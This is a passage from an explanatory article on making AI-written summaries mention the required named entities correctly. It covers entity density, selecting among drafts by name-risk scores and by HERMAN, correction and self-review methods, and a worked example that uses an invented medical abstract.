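| Human summary | 8.8 | 15.1 | not included |

Round 2 got the most votes, but 61% of votes went to later rounds, the median choice was round 3, and support dropped in the last round. The readers seem to have wanted about 15 names per 100 tokens, close to the density in human-written summaries. This evidence is weak because the readers rarely agreed on individual articles (a kappa of 0.11) and had all helped develop the method. Round 2 also has hardly more names than the ordinary prompt produced, so much of the apparent improvement comes from starting with a vague summary.

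Packing too many names into a summary can make it awkward to read. One article described a cyberattack on the French television network TV5Monde, which its director, Yves Bigot, had confirmed. To fit in more names, GPT-4 shortened this to "TV5Monde, under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves Bigot". The readers preferred the earlier version, which had fewer names and read more naturally. In a scientific summary, merging sentences could also attach a result to the wrong drug.

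Fifteen names per 100 tokens would be a poor target for a scientific summary, because the figure comes from news articles and was counted with a general-purpose NER tool that would miss methods and datasets. The prompt's definition of a missing name, one relevant to "the main story", also needs changing. For a paper, the user can replace it with a list of required names and stop revising when the summary includes them all.

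Before language models could follow such instructions, some researchers built the requirement into the summarizer. *Controllable Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Guiding Entities* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that starts with a chosen name, writes backward to the beginning of the sentence and then forward to the end. This guarantees one name per sentence. Raters found its summaries more informative but less grammatical than those of the two strongest competing systems.

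Forcing a name into a sentence doesn't make the sentence true. A model that starts from "apixaban" could write that the network reached an AUROC of 0.84 for apixaban, when that was the result for warfarin. A prompt that only says "mention apixaban" has the same weakness. Listing the name with its fact, as in "apixaban: AUROC 0.71", is safer.

### Choosing among drafts

A user can also ask for several drafts and keep the best one. The choice depends heavily on the score. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, had BART write 77 drafts of each summary and calculated

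name risk = 100 × (1 − source precision).

They kept the drafts with the lowest risk and chose the one to which BART assigned the highest probability. On XSum, the average risk was 6.9%, compared with 27.7% for BART's usual output. In ten summaries that two people checked, the share of names used correctly rose from 49% to 62%.

ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 40.2, mostly because of how Akani and colleagues generated and ranked the drafts. The selection rule caused little of the loss, since choosing the most probable of the 77 drafts without checking any names gave 40.3.

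Name risk misses two kinds of error. It counts any name that appears in the source as safe, but in a separate check of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, annotators found that about 10% of such names were used wrongly. Like source precision, it also ignores omissions, so it would rank the vague Summary B from the section on scoring above Summary A. Akani and colleagues did not measure recall, so their results don't show how often this happened.

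A program can check drafts without favoring vague ones. HERMAN, which Zhao and colleagues trained to verify quantities, scores the candidate summaries from beam search and picks the one with the best support. The average number of quantities in BART's summaries stayed about the same (0.89 before and 0.92 after) and rose for two older summarizers. Choosing the shortest draft instead lowered BART's average to 0.69.

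It is less clear whether HERMAN made the quantities more accurate. Three readers compared 37 pairs of summaries and all agreed on 19. Of those, they found HERMAN's choice more faithful in 12 and the original in 7. If either choice were equally likely to be favored, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. In one case, HERMAN replaced a correct summary about the death of a three-year-old girl with one that gave her age as six.

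For scientific summaries, a better rule is to reject drafts with unsupported names and then choose the one with the most required names. This works only if at least one draft includes the required names. Suppose each draft has an independent 60% chance of including each of four required names. A single draft then includes all four 13% of the time, and at least one of ten drafts does so 75% of the time. But if the model almost always writes "a blood thinner" for apixaban, generating more drafts won't help much, and correcting a single draft is quicker.

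### Correcting the draft

The simplest way to correct an unsupported name is to replace it with a name of the same type from the source. Akani and colleagues describe an earlier system that creates alternative summaries this way and then selects among them. The selection is essential because the new name may also be wrong where it is placed, and a simple search won't catch that error, since the name does appear in the source. Zhao and colleagues used almost the same operation to create false summaries for training HERMAN, replacing a correct quantity with another of the same type from the article.

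A model can also review its own draft. Liu and colleagues gave each model the source and its draft, and asked it to find errors, missing claims and unjustified statements before revising. Human summaries won 64% of comparisons for faithfulness, down from 68% with the same detailed instructions but no review, and 69% for informativeness, down from 71%, so the models may have improved slightly. Liu and colleagues think that revision tends to remove content the model is unsure about. If so, names from new papers would be especially likely to disappear, but this is a guess because the study did not count names.

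A specific correction is probably safer than a general request to improve the summary. The user can name what is missing and quote the source sentence that contains it. Any list of required names should come from the user or a separate extraction step, because a model that omitted a name when writing may miss it again when reviewing. Omission detectors can suggest names for the list, and language-model judges can help compare the summary's statements with the source.

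Links to the source make these corrections easier. TreeReader, a program by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), presents a paper as a tree of short summaries written by GPT-4o. The model attaches a reference to each key point, and the reader can hover over it to see the original passage.

The links can be wrong, since the same model writes the summary and chooses the references. A program can catch some mistakes by checking that each linked passage contains the names in the statement. Links from the summary don't help with omitted names, so the list of required names needs links too.

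### A worked example

This illustration uses the invented abstract about bleeding from the first section. The reader is a researcher who wants to compare results, so the required names are the artificial neural network, MIMIC-IV, major bleeding, AUROC, warfarin and apixaban. The prompt could be:

> Summarize the abstract in one sentence of at most 35 words, for researchers. Use only information in the abstract. Name the artificial neural network, MIMIC-IV, major bleeding and AUROC. Include the results for warfarin (0.84) and apixaban (0.71). Below the summary, list each required name and quote the sentence that supports it. If you left a name out, say so.

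Suppose the model writes this draft:

> An artificial neural network trained on MIMIC-IV predicted major bleeding with an AUROC of 0.84 for apixaban and 0.71 for another blood thinner, and beat logistic regression on eICU.

Three checks find three different errors:

| Check | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Search the abstract for every name in the draft | eICU isn't there | Delete "on eICU" |
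| Search the draft for every required name | Warfarin is missing | Replace "another blood thinner" with the name |
| Compare each result with its sentence in the abstract | Apixaban has warfarin's result | Give each drug its own figure |

Replacing "eICU" with "MIMIC-IV", the only database named in the abstract, would add a claim that the abstract doesn't support. The abstract gives MIMIC-IV as the source of the training data but doesn't give a source for the new patients. A search for names wouldn't catch this, because "MIMIC-IV" appears in the abstract.

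The corrected summary has 29 words, which leaves room for the figure for logistic regression:

> An artificial neural network trained on MIMIC-IV predicted major bleeding with an AUROC of 0.84 for warfarin and 0.71 for apixaban, compared with 0.69 for logistic regression for both drugs.

If a model made the corrections, the user should run all three checks again, because a rewrite that restores warfarin can lose MIMIC-IV.
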